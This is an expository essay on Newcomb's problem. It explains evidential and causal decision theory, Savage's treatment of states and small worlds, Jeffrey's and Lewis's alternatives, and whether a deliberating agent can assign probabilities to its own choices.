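# Newcomb's problem and the question of what counts as an agent's observation

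## What is Newcomb's problem, and what is an observation in decision theory?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The agent faces two boxes and may take one or both. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and filled the boxes based on that forecast. Two principles of rational choice that each look safe on their own lead to opposite choices, and philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years. Much of the debate is about probability and causation, but some of it is about what the agent knows when it chooses and where the boundary lies between the agent and the world it reasons about.

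The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts, and introduced it to philosophers in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

In the version that most authors now use, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. In Nozick's original version, both boxes were opaque, and the agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor, with no number attached (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). Neither difference affects the structure of the case. Today the predictor is commonly said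 to have been right in 99% of previous cases, as in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023).

| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The rows of this table are *acts*, the options the agent chooses between. The columns are *states*, the ways things might be, apart from the act. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, here a sum of money.

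### The two arguments and their arithmetic

Nozick restated both arguments in a 1974 reply to *Scientific American* readers, which Gardner printed in his column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The dominance argument compares the two choices within each column of the table. The predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the box or not. If it is there, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both states, so the agent should take both boxes.

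The expected-utility argument compares the expected payoff of each row. An agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque box empty, because the predictor foresaw the choice, while an agent who takes only the opaque box will almost certainly find the million in it. The argument concludes that the agent should take only the opaque box.

To put numbers on this we need *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Write *a* for the probability that the opaque box is full given that the agent takes one box, and *b* for the probability that it is full given that the agent takes both. Assume also that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Then:

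- Expected value of one-boxing: 1,000,000 × *a*
- Expected value of two-boxing: 1,000,000 × *b* + 1,000

If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act the agent performs, *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.01. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses this calculation and recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it.

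*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The agent's choice has no effect on what is already in the box, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability *q* that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing, which is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*, however accurate the predictor is.

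The two theories therefore disagree about whether *a* and *b* may differ when the agent weighs its acts. If they may, one-boxing wins as soon as *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.001. For a predictor with the same accuracy *p* on both acts, *a* is *p* and *b* is 1 − *p*, so the condition is 2*p* − 1 > 0.001, or *p* > 0.5005. Many of the readers whose letters Nozick reviewed arrived at the same cutoff. It is a strikingly low bar. A predictor that does slightly better than a coin, at 50.05%, is already enough to separate the theories, and nothing in the conflict requires a near-infallible being. (An agent for whom the second half-million matters less than the first would have a different cutoff.)

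"Right 99% of the time" is ambiguous, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The formula uses the probability of the prediction given the act, but a track record may instead give how often the act matched, given the prediction. Suppose a predictor forecast one-boxing for 900 of 1,000 players, of whom 810 took one box, and two-boxing for the other 100, of whom 90 took both. Each kind of forecast was right 90% of the time. But of the 180 people who took both boxes, 90 found the million, so *b* is 0.5, not 0.1. EDT still recommends one box, with an expected payoff of about $988,000 against $501,000 for two, but the gap is much smaller than on the usual reading, which gives $900,000 against $101,000.

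### Why neither argument settles it

Nobody in the dispute thinks dominance reasoning is always sound. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as her states, notices that she has more fun in either state if she doesn't study, and concludes that not studying dominates. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning works only when the states are independent of the acts.

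Schwarz distinguishes the two theories by the kind of independence they require between states and acts. EDT requires *probabilistic* independence, which means that learning the act would not change the probability of the state. CDT requires *causal* independence, which means that the act has no influence on the state. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the agent's choice.

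The table can also be redrawn with the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Then one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. Weighting these payoffs by 99% and 1% gives expected values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing again. A causal decision theorist will reject this table because, once the contents are in place, the agent's choice influences whether the predictor is right, so the disagreement is now about which states the table should use.

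Nozick argued against relying on conditional probabilities alone with a story about a man who does not know whether S or T is his father. S carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also a tendency towards scholarly life. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing the academic life would be evidence that S is his father, and so that he will die young. He therefore goes into baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since no career choice can change who the father is. He concluded that dominance can be set aside only where acts *influence* states. He also warned that a clear case does not by itself settle a parallel hard one, because whatever makes one clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

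One-boxers reply that they end up rich. Two-boxers answer that this is the wrong comparison. William Bamberger, an economist whose letter Nozick quoted, objected that the one-boxer's calculation compares the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two, when the question is what a given individual would get from each act. Schwarz draws an analogy with air travel, where business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket will not make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers who became millionaires had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. A one-boxer can accept all of this and still ask why a method is rational if its users predictably leave with $1,000.

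Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31.2% of those who answered the question accept or lean towards one box, 39.0% accept or lean towards two, and about 30% gave some other answer. Roughly 1,070 respondents answered it; the remaining two-fifths skipped it or did not consider themselves familiar enough with it. One box was more popular among readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in the 1970s. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two, though people who write to a magazine about a puzzle are not a random sample.

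The set-up is fantastical, but ordinary situations may have the same structure. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection with the same title, Spencer mentions monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas as possible cases.

### The observation term

MacDermott and colleagues write the two theories in a form that makes the difference easy to see. Let D be the agent's decision, d a particular act, U the utility of the outcome, and Obs whatever the agent has observed, with o as its value. An agent picks the d that gives the highest value of:

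- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]

E stands for expected value and the vertical bar for "given". The only difference is the *do*, which marks an *intervention*, meaning that a variable is set from outside and cut off from its usual causes. In Newcomb's problem, the usual causes of the choice include the disposition that the predictor detected. Conditioning on D = d keeps that link, so the act is evidence about the prediction, whereas intervening cuts the link, so the act is no longer evidence about it.

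Two imaginary studies show what each formula measures. To estimate the EDT quantity, a researcher could watch many similar people play and record what they chose and what they won. One-boxers would average about $990,000. For the CDT quantity, MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the researcher assigns the acts in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The one-box and two-box groups would then find the million equally often, and the two-box group would average $1,000 more.

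Both formulas contain the term Obs = o, but neither comes with a rule for what belongs in it. In the graphs that MacDermott and colleagues use, a variable is an observation if the modeller draws a dashed arrow from it to the decision. They draw no such arrow in the standard Newcomb problem, so the term is empty, and one can do the whole calculation without noticing it.

Adding one fact to the observation term can change EDT's advice. In an exercise by Schwarz, the predictor, a demon in his version, threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice unless the agent pays £100,000. By EDT's standard, the agent should pay. Once the contents are in the observation term, the act is no longer evidence about them, so even an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes. A good predictor would presumably have foreseen that and left the box empty. If the predictor is right 95% of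 the time, as in Schwarz's calculation, the agent expects £51,000 if the contents are revealed, and £850,000 if it pays for silence and then takes one box.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. In the standard problem, the agent has nothing to observe, so the only policies are "take one box" and "take both". If the second box were transparent, there would be two possible observations, full or empty, and therefore four policies.

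A reasonable first definition of an observation is information that the agent has before it acts and can make its act depend on. Information can meet one of these two conditions without meeting the other, and the word also has a third sense that is broader than either.

"Observation" sometimes means *evidence that the agent holds before choosing*, such as the predictor's track record, which is the source of the 99% figure. The problem supplies only one track record, so no policy in the standard model specifies different choices for different records. The record enters the calculation through the probabilities, and the observation term stays empty.

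Sometimes an observation is *an input that a policy responds to*. MacDermott and colleagues treat an agent that randomises in this way: it observes a source of randomness and then acts. A coin that lands heads gives the agent no information about the boxes, yet the act depends on it. (Nozick excluded this route to outwitting the predictor. If the predictor foresees that the agent will leave the choice to chance, the opaque box stays empty.)

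Sometimes "observation" means *anything the agent learns*, including its own act. EDT's usual slogan is to choose the act with the best news value, which suggests this reading because news is something one learns. But suppose the observation term included the agent's act before the agent compared its options. For an agent that had already observed itself one-boxing, the value of two-boxing would be an expectation conditional on taking only one box and taking both. That condition has probability zero, so the expectation is undefined under the ordinary definition of conditional probability, which divides by the probability of the condition.

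The uses are hardest to distinguish in a *deterministic decision problem*, where facts settled before the choice entail the act. Those facts may be the past and the laws of nature, or an agent's program and its input.

Newcomb's problem does not have to be deterministic. Nozick noted that predictability does not logically imply determinism, since it is logically possible for an uncaused decision to cause an earlier prediction. Determinism does not imply predictability either, because the laws might have consequences that no procedure can compute. But if the problem is deterministic, an agent that knew enough of the earlier facts and could work out what they entail would have evidence, before choosing, that settles which box or boxes it takes.

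## Does "the world" in a decision problem include the person deciding?

The *agent boundary* in a decision theory is the line between the agent and the world it reasons about. Where this line falls determines whether the theory allows for an agent that can work out its own act in advance. A table with acts in the rows and states in the columns already contains such a line, because the states describe how things are apart from the act. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this layout its classic mathematical form, and his definitions work only if the states leave out the person deciding.

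### Savage's eggs

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, defined *the world* as "the object about which the person is concerned". A *state* describes that object and leaves out nothing relevant, and an *event* is a set of states. If the person wonders whether an egg is rotten, the world is the egg, and its two states are "good" and "rotten". If the person wonders which eggs in a dozen are rotten, the world is the dozen, with 2¹² = 4,096 states.

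A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. In Savage's main example, a bowl already holds five good eggs, and the person has to decide what to do with a sixth.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
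| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

Savage identified each act with its row, which is a function *f* that assigns a consequence *f*(*s*) to each state *s*. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for example, is the function with *f*(good) = six-egg omelet and *f*(rotten) = no omelet. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states, which are the same for every act.

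The saucer row contains an observation, since the person looks at the egg and then either adds it to the bowl or doesn't. Savage counted the looking and the response to it as one act, because he treated the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. By looking, the person learns of an event in the world, here that the egg is good or that it is rotten. If no event in the world concerns what the person does, then the person cannot observe their own act in this model.

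### What goes wrong if a state includes the act

Suppose one state is "the egg is good and the person throws it away". Throwing the egg away has an obvious consequence in that state. But breaking it into the bowl needs a consequence there too, because an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. That consequence would have to be what happens when the person breaks into the bowl an egg that the person throws away. Any consequence, such as "six-egg omelet", would satisfy the mathematics, but none would describe something that could happen in that state. Two rival acts can both have real consequences in a state only if the state leaves open which of them the person performs.

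Nozick constructed a case in which the states are the acts themselves. In a version with dollar amounts filled in, act A pays $10 if the agent does B and nothing if the agent does A. Act B pays $6 if the agent does A and nothing if the agent does B. The agent therefore never gets paid. The agent is indifferent and decides by tossing a coin, so each state has a probability of one half. By Savage's formula, A has an expected value of $5 and B has an expected value of $3, so the agent should choose A, although both acts are worthless.

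Savage came close to this difficulty. His list of things a person might be uncertain about runs from a single egg to "the exact and entire past, present, and future history of the universe". That history includes whatever the person is about to do, but Savage did not raise this as an objection. He was tempted to adopt the universe as the world once and for all, since he thought that taking the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. He decided against it because the universe is too vague an object, and because in mathematical experience small worlds made for the purpose work better.

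Savage wrote that consequences might be called "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world", so he had some sense of the person as separate from the world. But he was suggesting a name. His definition of a state requires only that it leave no relevant aspect of the world undescribed, and it does not exclude the person's choice from that description.

### Small worlds

Taken to its limit, Savage's theory would have a person make a single decision about how to live, with a response ready for every contingency. He called this task "utterly ridiculous" and noted that people can't even plan a picnic that way. In practice they isolate a small problem, or "small world," and treat it as if it were the whole. Savage could not give criteria for choosing small worlds and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

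Savage could still define a small world as one whose states are sets of states of the *grand world*, the full-sized one. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state of a one-egg world, but in a twelve-egg world it covers 2,048 states, one for each possible condition of the other eleven eggs. The consequences of a small world are also less final than they look. In Savage's example, Jones might win a convertible in a lottery. The convertible has a definite value in the small world, but in the grand world its value depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm.

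Treating a prize as having a fixed value can distort the probabilities inferred from a person's choices. Suppose that Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one equally likely, and that a convertible is worth three times as much to him in a sunny one. He will then value a ticket that wins the car if the summer is sunny three times as highly as one that wins it if the summer is wet. Anyone who assumes that the car is worth the same to him in either case will conclude that he gives sunshine a probability of 3/4, when he gives it 1/2. Savage used the term *pseudo-microcosm* for a small world that satisfies his axioms but may yield the wrong probabilities. He felt that the danger of being misled by one was remote, but admitted that he had no practical test for it and that this was "ground for caution".

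Savage's caution about small worlds does not extend to Newcomb's problem. He checked small worlds against a grand world in which every act is a function on the states, so those states must leave open which act is chosen. His test can show that the value of a prize varies with the state, but not that the state varies with the act, because nothing in the grand world represents such a dependence.

### Two ways to label the columns

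In Newcomb's problem, both tables in the previous section qualify as small worlds. The columns are "full" and "empty" in the contents table, and "predictor right" and "predictor wrong" in the accuracy table. Every column is compatible with either act, so both acts are well-defined functions in Savage's sense.

Savage's formula nevertheless gives opposite answers for the two tables. With the contents table, taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff, whatever the probabilities of the columns. With the accuracy table and a 99% probability of "right", taking one box has the higher expected payoff, $990,000 against $11,000. The acts, payoffs and story are the same in both tables, and only the column labels differ.

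Savage's advice to take the larger world ought to help here. A world large enough to include both sets of labels has four states, one for each combination:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque box is full | Agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 | Agent takes both and gets $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box is empty | Agent takes both and gets $1,000 | Agent takes one box and gets $0 |

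Each of these states entails an act. For example, if the box is full and the forecast was right, then the predictor forecast one-boxing and the agent takes one box. The world that combines the two tables therefore includes the agent. Using this larger world does cause a problem in this case, because no state leaves the agent a choice.

Nozick spelled out the same connection. "The predictor is right" amounts to "the agent takes one box and the opaque box is full, or takes both and it is empty". Conversely, one can define "full" from the act and whether the predictor is right. He also showed why at most one of the tables can normally have states that are probabilistically independent of the acts. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever act the agent performs, then the box is full with probability *p* given one-boxing and 1 − *p* given two-boxing, and these are equal only if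 *p* is 1/2. If instead the box is full with probability *q* whichever act the agent performs, then the predictor is right with probability *q* given one-boxing and 1 − *q* given two-boxing, which again are equal only if *q* is 1/2.

An evidential decision theorist who wants states independent of the act will choose the accuracy table. A causal decision theorist needs states that the act doesn't influence. By that standard, giving "right" a fixed 99% weight repeats the mistake of the student who treated "will pass" as a background condition.

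Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, contains a thought experiment that supports the causalist's choice of table. A friend who helped to fill the boxes knows what is in them and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can follow her advice without seeing the signal, or even without having such a friend. The argument depends on the fact that someone could know the contents without knowing the choice. Nobody could know both the contents and whether the predictor was right without also knowing what the agent will do. A one-boxer can answer that the agent has to choose on the information it has, not on what the friend knows. So the thought experiment shows that the contents can serve as states in the table, but not that the act can't be evidence about them.

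In one of the *Scientific American* letters, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar questioned even the first part. He suggested that the opaque box might be neither full nor empty until somebody opens it, just as an electron in the two-slit experiment doesn't definitely go through one slit or the other. In the reply that Gardner printed, Nozick imagined a second box that is transparent on its far side, with someone staring into it for a week before the choice. On Kalelkar's view, this should be a significantly different decision problem, but it did not seem so to Nozick. He seems right about the box's contents, since what the onlooker sees is a fact about the world whether or not the agent observes it.

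### Jeffrey's answer: put the act in the world

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory does not need states to be free of acts. In it, acts, states and outcomes are all *propositions*, claims that can be true or false. They belong to a single algebra, so the agent can negate them and join them with "and" and "or". "The agent takes one box" is one proposition, "the opaque box is full" is another, and "the predictor is right" is a compound of the two. An act differs from other propositions only in that the agent can make it true.

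Savage attached one probability to each column. Jeffrey used two tables, as Schmidtz and Wright explain: one gives the desirability of each combination of act and state, and the other gives the probability of each state *given* each act. The expected utility of an act A is then

U(A) = Σ U(A and S) × P(S given A),

where the sum runs over the states S. The student's bad table becomes harmless under this rule. In Schwarz's version, studying has a utility of 1 if she passes and −8 if she fails, while not studying has a utility of 5 if she passes and −2 if she fails. Not studying still dominates. But she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, so studying comes to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and not studying comes to 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6.

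For the same reason, the labels in Newcomb's problem stop mattering. EDT uses this calculation, which gives each act the same expected payoff with the contents table as with the accuracy table. The columns aren't even necessary, since Schwarz describes a "state-free" method that lists the possible outcomes of each act and weights them by their probability given the act. The calculation also gives the right answer for Nozick's worthless bets, because the probability that the agent does B given that it does A is zero, and so both acts have an expected value of zero.

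Jeffrey's agent is fully part of the world that it has beliefs about. Acts therefore have probabilities like any other proposition, and the formula applies only to acts with a probability above zero. Whether an agent can sensibly assign such probabilities while it is still deciding is disputed. Causal decision theorists also object that the formula does not distinguish a state that an act brings about from a state that the act merely indicates. It treats studying, which makes passing more likely, the same way as one-boxing, which is only evidence that the box was already full.

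### Lewis's answer: states that describe what depends on what

Savage's omelet example already hinted at another approach. He considered someone who doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet, and proposed splitting the two states of the egg into four, according to whether a bad egg would spoil the dish. "A bad egg would spoil it" is an unusual state because it describes what would follow if the person did something, and it can be true whether or not the person does it.

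The philosopher David Lewis built his version of causal decision theory, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), on states of this kind. A *dependency hypothesis* is a complete specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, and the agent is usually unsure which. Write K for a dependency hypothesis, C(K) for the agent's degree of belief in it, and V(A and K) for the value of performing act A if K is true. Then the expected utility of A is

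U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(A and K),

where the sum runs over all the dependency hypotheses. Acts are still propositions, as they are for Jeffrey, but each K leaves open which act the agent performs, as Savage's functions require. A hypothesis about how things depend on the act does not itself depend on the act. Causal independence is therefore part of what a state is, and the modeller does not have to check for it table by table.

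If Jeffrey's rule used the same hypotheses, it would differ from Lewis's only in weighting each hypothesis by C(K given A) instead of C(K). Lewis and Jeffrey agree about what each act is worth under each hypothesis, but disagree about whether an agent evaluating an act may revise its opinion of the hypotheses as if it had learned that it performs that act.

In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent should assign belief to only two hypotheses: "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". The agent's degree of belief in the first replaces *q* in the earlier CDT calculation, so two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more. Labelling the predictor right or wrong doesn't change this result, because the payoffs and their weights are the same as before. Under "full whatever I do", taking both boxes makes the predictor wrong and pays $1,001,000. Under "empty whatever I do", it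 makes the predictor right and pays $1,000.

The agent may also have some degree of belief *r* in a third hypothesis, that the box is full if the agent takes one box and empty if the agent takes both. This hypothesis adds $1,000,000 × *r* to the expected value of one-boxing and nothing to the million-dollar part of the expected value of two-boxing, so one-boxing is better once *r* exceeds 0.001. A causal decision theorist who is 99.8% sure that the choice has no influence on the box should therefore take one box. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing only if the agent is nearly certain about the causal structure, which the usual version of the problem stipulates.

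Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar conclusion. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal effect on the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule out such an effect. They illustrate the general point with smoking and the statistician Ronald Fisher's hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. If the columns of the decision table are "will get cancer" and "won't get cancer", smoking seems to dominate, since it is pleasant either way. They recommend using "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer" instead, which are effectively dependency hypotheses. In their simplified table, where smokers are sure to get cancer if smoking causes it, smoking is worthwhile only if its pleasure exceeds the value of avoiding cancer multiplied by the probability that smoking causes cancer.

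They also say that they would switch to two boxes if the opaque box became transparent, and that the *only* change would be in their confidence that the contents are independent of the choice. This overlooks the fact that somebody who looks into the box also learns what is in it. That alone would make an evidential decision theorist switch, even one who never doubted the causal story.

Some of Nozick's correspondents thought that a real Newcomb predictor might force us to accept backward causation, in which case the third hypothesis would deserve serious belief. Newcomb tested their view with a case in which the predictor writes down a number and the agent wins the million only if that number is prime, since a choice seemingly cannot make a number prime. Nozick replied on the believers' behalf that the choice would affect which number the predictor wrote down, not whether that number was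 prime. Specifying a dependency hypothesis requires such distinctions, and drawing them takes a good grasp of causation. Schwarz counts it as an advantage of the evidential theory that probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence.

Lewis's hypotheses may also specify only the chances of an act's outcomes, rather than which outcome it would have. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that he denied there is always a fact about which outcome an unperformed act would have had, but thought there was a fact about the chances of its outcomes. If a machine will toss a coin only when the agent presses a button, the true hypothesis may specify that pressing it would give a 50% chance of heads, without specifying how the coin would land.

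### Does the agent have to be somewhere else?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed timeless decision theory, considers it a virtue in a decision theory to be compatible with a "grand-system" view, in which one description covers the whole universe without dividing it into a decider and an environment. This view has a precedent in physics. Hugh Everett argued for what is now called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics partly because cosmology has to describe a universe that nobody can measure from outside.

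Savage's theory fails by this standard because it needs an actor outside the world. One could easily use the theory for years without noticing this. A chemist who calculates the colour of a dye may model only the atoms of one molecule. The model leaves out the measuring instrument, but it also leaves out the solvent, so the omission doesn't imply that instruments have a special status. Likewise, a model of the egg leaves out the person making the omelet along with the stove and the rest of the kitchen. The only boundary in this "petty-system" view is between what the modeller has chosen to describe and everything else.

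Nozick needed a wider sense of "the world" than this, and he arguably shifted between two meanings of "state". In his tables a state is a column, separate from the act. But he stated the dominance principle in terms of a *partition* of states of the world, as if each column were a group of finer states. That wording alone doesn't show a shift in meaning, since Savage also built the states of a small world by grouping those of a larger one. The accuracy table is stronger evidence. There, "the predictor is right" groups "one box and full" with "both boxes and empty", so the finer states must be combinations of an act and a state in Savage's sense. Nozick could hardly have avoided this if he wanted to compare the two tables. But a dominance principle that applies to any partition of a world that includes the agent differs from Savage's, and it needs the extra condition about influence that Nozick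 went on to add.

Even a small model can contain the agent. Lewis retold the prisoner's dilemma with boxes. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each may take a small box holding $1,000 in addition to a large one. The large box holds $1,000,000 unless the *other* player takes the $1,000. If the other player is an exact replica, each player's choice is excellent evidence about what is in the large box, and the game has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Here too, whether taking the money dominates depends on how the columns are labeled. It dominates if the labels are "the other player leaves the $1,000" and "the other player takes it", but not if they are "the other player acts like me" and "the other player acts unlike me". In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, leaving the money is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good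 sign about what the replica does but has no effect on it.

Programmers have run prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. When a program meets a copy of itself, the code it reads is a complete description of the agent. Savage assumed that his idealised person makes no logical mistakes and, as he noted, "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". The output of a program that always finishes is such a proposition. A perfect reasoner that recognised the code as its own would therefore already know which act it was going to perform before comparing it with any other.

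## Can an agent treat its own choice as something it observes?

A perfect reasoner might deduce its own act, but an ordinary person standing in front of two boxes can only make a good guess. Should that guess count as information about what is in the boxes? The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the *do* notation, distinguishes two ways of looking at what a person does. Seen from outside, it is a reaction to the person's beliefs, character and surroundings, and so it is evidence about them. Considered from inside, by someone who is still deciding, it is an option that the person sets. (Pearl uses "act" for the first and "action" for the second, but most decision theorists use the words interchangeably.)

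Suppose half of a population has a gene that causes cancer. 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else have an urge to smoke, and only the urge influences whether people smoke. Of those with the urge, 80% smoke, as do 20% of those without it. An observer who sees a stranger smoking should assign a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% to the stranger having the gene, compared with 26% for a stranger who doesn't smoke. But if experimenters decided at random who smokes, half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers would have the gene.

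Under Pearl's rule, an agent should use the experimenters' figure for itself. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, states the rule as the *do* version of expected utility, which CDT uses. This version differs from EDT's only if the model includes causes of the choice that also affect the outcome. A comment in the forum discussion *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* points out that EDT and CDT agree whenever an agent intervenes in an isolated system from outside.

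The philosopher Huw Price thinks Pearl concedes too much. As Hájek reports in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Price objects to the idea that agents have evidence about how they will choose but should ignore it. In his view, no such evidence exists from the agent's own perspective.

### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who comes into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. Something seems wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about a matter that is his to decide. According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), predictions and decisions both give people a view of their own future, but predictions rest on evidence, while decisions rest on reasons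 for acting.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended a much stronger claim, which Levi summarised as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, splits it into two theses. The weak thesis is that agents do not give probabilities of zero or one to the options they are choosing between, and the strong thesis is that they give them no probabilities at all. According to the strong thesis, someone who is deciding between one box and two cannot be 70% confident of taking one. A bystander can have that confidence, and so could the same person the day before, since Levi allowed people to predict their own future choices.

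One of Spohn's arguments for the strong thesis is about betting. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains tomorrow, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Their *betting rate* for rain is 90/200, or 45%, and many theorists identify this rate with their probability for rain. Now suppose someone prefers staying in to going out, and the difference is worth $4 to them. They would gain $5 from a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if they go out, so they should buy it and go out. They would gain only $2 from a ticket that costs $4 and pays $6, so they should refuse it and stay in. Both tickets cost two-thirds of the prize. The person's willingness to bet therefore depends on the size of the gain and not on the ratio of price to prize, so they have no betting rate for going out that could be identified with a probability.

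Rabinowicz replies that this argument assumes that people who buy the ticket are certain to go out, and that such certainty conflicts with the weak thesis. In his own version, which drops this assumption, the offer of a bet makes the act more likely, so the bet can't measure how likely the act was before. He accepts that agents have no betting rates for their present options, but concludes that an agent can have a probability without a matching betting rate. Hájek, for example, is almost sure that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. The bet's effect on his sleep doesn't mean he had no probability for falling asleep before the bet.

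There may even be a bet that avoids the interference. Rabinowicz imagines an agent that commits to a price for a ticket on its own act without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell the ticket. The commitment gives it no new reason to perform or avoid the act. If the agent judges the commitment by its worse side, it will accept only a price at which buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. An agent that is 60% confident of taking one box would accept a price of $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant about which side of a bet they will be on, so this is more a proof that such a bet can exist than a practical method.

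Levi's main argument assumes that a theory of choice should be able to rule out some available options. He imagines an agent that chooses an act and a bet on that act together. Suppose that taking both boxes is rational, and that a ticket costs $100 and pays $100 if the agent takes both. An agent that takes both boxes loses nothing by also buying the ticket. Levi infers that the agent would pay the full $100, so it must assign probability 1 to the rational act. But he also holds that an option is not available to an agent that is sure it won't take it. Only rational options would then be available, so the theory could not rule any of them out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent assigns probabilities to its own options.

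Rabinowicz objects that being willing to take a package does not imply being willing to take each part of it. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate unless sure of changing lanes. Likewise, an agent with any doubt about taking both boxes shouldn't pay $100 for the ticket alone. Hájek adds that rational agents need not be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are, they may need to deliberate to find out which option is rational, and until they do, every option remains possible for all they know. I think these replies succeed against the claim that probabilities for one's own choices are incoherent. But *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) makes the more limited claim that these probabilities cause trouble only for those who also want principles of choice to have options to rule out.

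Spohn also argues that act probabilities have no use, because people choose the option they like best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz answers that these probabilities could help an agent decide which options to spend time considering. They can also affect the decision itself, as in the story "Death in Damascus". Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will wait for him in the predicted city. The more the man leans towards one city, the more likely it is that Death has predicted it, so the other city looks better.

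The philosopher James Joyce also rejects the thesis, but for a different reason. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, because these beliefs are closely tied to the immediate causes of the acts. An agent can therefore create evidence about its act that outweighs any earlier correlation. Liu and Price regard Joyce's position as the crowding-out thesis in different terminology, and the two do have a lot in common. On both views, a record of past choices does not constrain the beliefs of someone who is still choosing as it constrains a bystander's.

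### What this means for one-boxing

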